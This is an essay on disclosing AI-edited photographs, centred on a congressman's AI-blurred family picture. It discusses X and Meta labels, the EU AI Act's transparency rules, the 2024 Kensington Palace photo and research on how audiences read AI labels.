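X has introduced two labels that might apply. In January 2026 it began marking some posts "Manipulated media". An announcement quoted in PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) describes the label as a warning about doctored media "intended to mislead or trick users", so this label also depends on intent.

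The other label, "Made with AI", was optional when X introduced it in March, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). Later that month, Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) explained that X also adds the label automatically when its system classifies an image as AI-generated or AI-edited. X's internal name for the notification includes "C2PA", so the system apparently looks for C2PA metadata.

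X does require disclosure in one situation. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that members of X's revenue-sharing program must disclose AI-generated videos of armed conflict. They lose their payments for 90 days after a first violation and permanently after a second. The rule does not cover a still picture of two men watching football.

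Khanna could have added a "Made with AI" label himself, and X might have added it for him if the file still had its C2PA metadata when he uploaded it. The coverage mentions only the Community Note, so X probably didn't add the label. Posting a screenshot of the edited picture, for example, would have removed the metadata but not the SynthID watermark.

The label would have been accurate but not very helpful, because it covers both edited and generated images. People who already thought the scene was fake could have taken it as confirmation, much as they took the note's "AI-generated".

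### A worked test from Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes more carefully between retouching and invention. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A company that provides an AI image tool must put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, in the tool's output. A person or organization that uses the tool professionally must disclose any deep fake they make with it. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies with tools already on the market had until 2 December, four days after Khanna's post, to comply with the marking rule.

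The marking rule doesn't cover "standard editing" or changes that leave the original and its meaning substantially intact. The European Commission (2026) gives examples on both sides of the line, and they can be matched to what happened in Khanna's picture:

| Change | Closest example from the Commission | Would it need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| The blur he says he asked for | Pixelating or blurring faces | No |
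| Warped faces in the family photos | Substantial facial modification | Arguably |
| Missing family photo | Removing an object so that the meaning changes | Probably not |
| Garbled lettering on the television | None that is close | Probably not |

The edit Khanna describes would therefore be exempt, but the picture he got back is a borderline case. The Commission also says that standard editing "does not involve generating new content", and a generative editor redraws the whole frame. Redrawing doesn't rule out the exemption by itself, because the Commission also exempts colorizing black-and-white photos and filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions. The exemption made no practical difference here, since OpenAI's software had watermarked the picture anyway.

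The AI Act's rule on visible labels depends on whether the picture is a deep fake. The Act defines this as content made or altered with AI that looks like real people, things or events and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The posted picture resembles real people in a real room, so the difficult question is whether someone would wrongly take it to be genuine or true.

According to the Commission, whether a picture is a deep fake depends on the content as a whole, and it can be one even if nobody meant to deceive. But changing an insignificant detail, such as removing a passerby from the background, may not make it one. By this standard the posted picture probably isn't a deep fake, because people who took it at face value would have been right about who was there and what they were doing. If the picture had shown an afternoon that never happened, it would very likely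 qualify, since the definition also covers events that could plausibly have happened.

Someone could reasonably argue that Khanna's photo needed a label. The Commission says that authenticity includes how content was made, and people took the post for an ordinary snapshot, which it wasn't quite. The Commission is also stricter about background edits in journalism. That would matter more for Olivia Reingold's election-night picture, where the shoes and the bag were the point, than for Khanna's, where nobody needed the frames on the shelf to judge whether he had watched the game.

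The labelling duty also exempts "purely personal" use, and the Commission's examples include deep fakes shared on social media in a personal capacity. It's debatable whether a congressman considering a run for president ever posts in a purely personal capacity. Living in California wouldn't by itself exempt him, because the rules can apply to people outside Europe who post deep fakes on the open internet.

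If the duty did apply, OpenAI's watermark wouldn't satisfy it, because the Commission says people must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool.

### Two precedents from 2024

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photo of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had been out of public view since abdominal surgery in January, and rumors were circulating about her health. People soon noticed inconsistencies, including a gap in Princess Charlotte's sleeve. That evening the Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images withdrew the picture. The princess apologized the next day and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

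The palace declined to release the original. Agence France-Presse's global news director said the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. Getty then added a note to an older photo of Queen Elizabeth II with her grandchildren and great-grandchildren, saying someone had digitally enhanced it before Getty received it. Other news organizations began to re-examine pictures the palace had supplied.

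The agencies' customers rely on them for photographs whose details are all genuine, so an altered sleeve was enough reason to reject the princess's photo, whether or not she had meant to deceive anyone. The agencies would probably have rejected Khanna's posted picture for the same reason. But politicians don't promise unaltered photos on their personal X accounts, and their followers there expect some vanity and retouching. Khanna also handled the aftermath better than the palace did, because he gave the unedited photo to a journalist.

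Meta had the opposite problem that year and labelled too much. It put "Made with AI" on Instagram pictures when it detected signs of AI tools, and photographers objected after the label appeared on photos they had barely edited. Some had only cropped a picture in Photoshop, according to PetaPixel. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". That September it moved the label into a menu for pictures only edited with AI, but kept it in plain view for pictures generated by AI.

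The new wording was less misleading but also less informative. Moving the notice was a better idea because it treated retouching and invention differently. But this works only if Meta can tell them apart, and it could easily misclassify a picture like Khanna's when it has only a SynthID watermark to go by.

Meta still labels AI content inconsistently. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's content decisions, cites reports that Meta properly labels only some of the output from its own AI tools. The Board says that for video, Meta relies on users to disclose their use of AI or on staff to refer cases to a policy team, and that this is inadequate for the amount of AI content people post.

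Sites also differ in how reliably they label AI content. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarized an audit that Indicator published in March. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, but the audit found significant gaps on other sites, including Instagram. People therefore can't conclude much from the lack of a label.

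### What people take an AI label to mean

Many people seem to read "AI-generated" as "AI made all of this". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which "AI-generated" labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. The drop in perceived accuracy was about a third as large as the drop from labelling a headline "false".

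The label's wording also matters. In other research in the review, participants correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and plain "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. X's "Manipulated media" label would therefore have implied more strongly than "Made with AI" that Khanna meant to mislead people.

The researchers then ran their own experiment, in which more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union judged claims paired with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on AI-generated images made false claims less believable, as intended, but also made true claims less believable. When labels were in use, people also found false claims with unlabelled, human-made images more convincing.

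Both side effects are relevant to Khanna. His claim was very probably true, and a bare AI label might have led people to doubt it. Widespread labelling could also help someone who stages a misleading photograph without AI, because people may take the missing label as a sign of honesty.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a written article on nearly 3,900 UK adults, who were selected at random rather than recruited as volunteers. Half saw the article with an "AI-generated" label and half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little effect on wider attitudes, such as support for the policy the article described.

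A policy article is very different from a family snapshot, and neither experiment was designed to compare the labels "AI-generated" and "AI-edited" on a retouched photograph. The results are a reason to expect that a vague label would have reduced trust in Khanna somewhat, but they don't show how much of that loss a more precise label would have prevented.

### Should people label every AI edit?

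Khanna's picture illustrates a good case for labelling AI-edited photos. A rule that exempts minor edits works only if people know how much they have changed. Someone who uses a blur brush does know, but Khanna asked an AI image editor for a blur and apparently didn't notice that it had also altered the television. If the rule were to mention AI whenever a generative editor has redrawn a picture, he wouldn't have had to judge whether the changes were important.

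Early disclosure also changes how people interpret a detector's result. When viewers found the watermark in Khanna's picture, it looked as though they had caught him. If he had already mentioned the edit, the same result would have supported what he said.

Some legislators would rather make companies responsible for labelling. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in the US Senate, would require AI providers to embed a visible disclosure in covered content, along with a machine-readable record of which system created or modified the content and when. Large platforms would have to show users that the content came from AI. The Federal Trade Commission could exempt trivial cases.

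If the law covered edits like Khanna's, the software would have labelled his picture automatically, so he couldn't have forgotten to disclose the edit. But if the label only identified AI content, people would still have had to guess what the scene really looked like.

That ambiguity is the main argument against labelling everything the same way. Suppose a site puts the same label on 900 retouched photographs and 100 pictures of invented scenes. Readers who take the label to mean "invented" will be wrong nine times out of ten, while those who have learned that it usually means "retouched" may ignore it on the 100 pictures where it matters most.

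Changing the words to "AI-edited" would help, but not enough. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House published a photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that had been altered to make her appear to be crying. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted the original. The altered photo and Khanna's both started with a real scene, so "AI-edited" would be accurate for both. But the label would leave out the most important difference, which is that the White House's edit invented an emotional reaction while Khanna's mostly distorted a bookshelf.

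It is also hard to decide which edits should require a label. Phones routinely use AI to sharpen pictures and reduce noise, so a rule covering every AI edit would apply to a huge number of ordinary snapshots. Photographers have already complained about Meta putting "Made with AI" labels on their real photos.

A sensible compromise is to disclose when a generative model has redrawn a picture, and to say what the edit was for. Color correction and noise reduction wouldn't need a label unless they changed what the picture seemed to show. Disclosure should be expected of public figures but not enforced by law, at least for harmless family photos. A politician's followers have more reason to care about accuracy than a private person's friends do, and the explanation can easily go in the caption.

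### What Khanna could have written

A U.S. House of Representatives (2025) bill from Representative Bill Foster, about AI content that federal officials publish, offers a useful model. It calls for a disclaimer in plain language that says AI created or altered the content and briefly explains how, and with what technology. For a family photo, one line could do most of that:

"Real photo, edited with AI to hide family pictures. Other details may have changed too."

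"Real photo" answers the question that caused most of the trouble, which was whether the photo was real. The rest of the first sentence explains why the photo was edited and why the shelf looks strange. The second sentence covers the television and the missing frame, even if Khanna hadn't noticed them. "I used AI to blur a family picture" would have been shorter, but it would have repeated the mistake in his first reply by describing the edit he requested rather than the result.

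Even with a label, some people would have doubted him, since anyone can write "real photo" under a fake one. He would still have needed the original to persuade them. But contributors would have had less reason to write a note calling the picture AI-generated, and readers who saw such a note could have compared it with his explanation immediately.

He could also have posted the version with white boxes first, which would hardly have needed an explanation.
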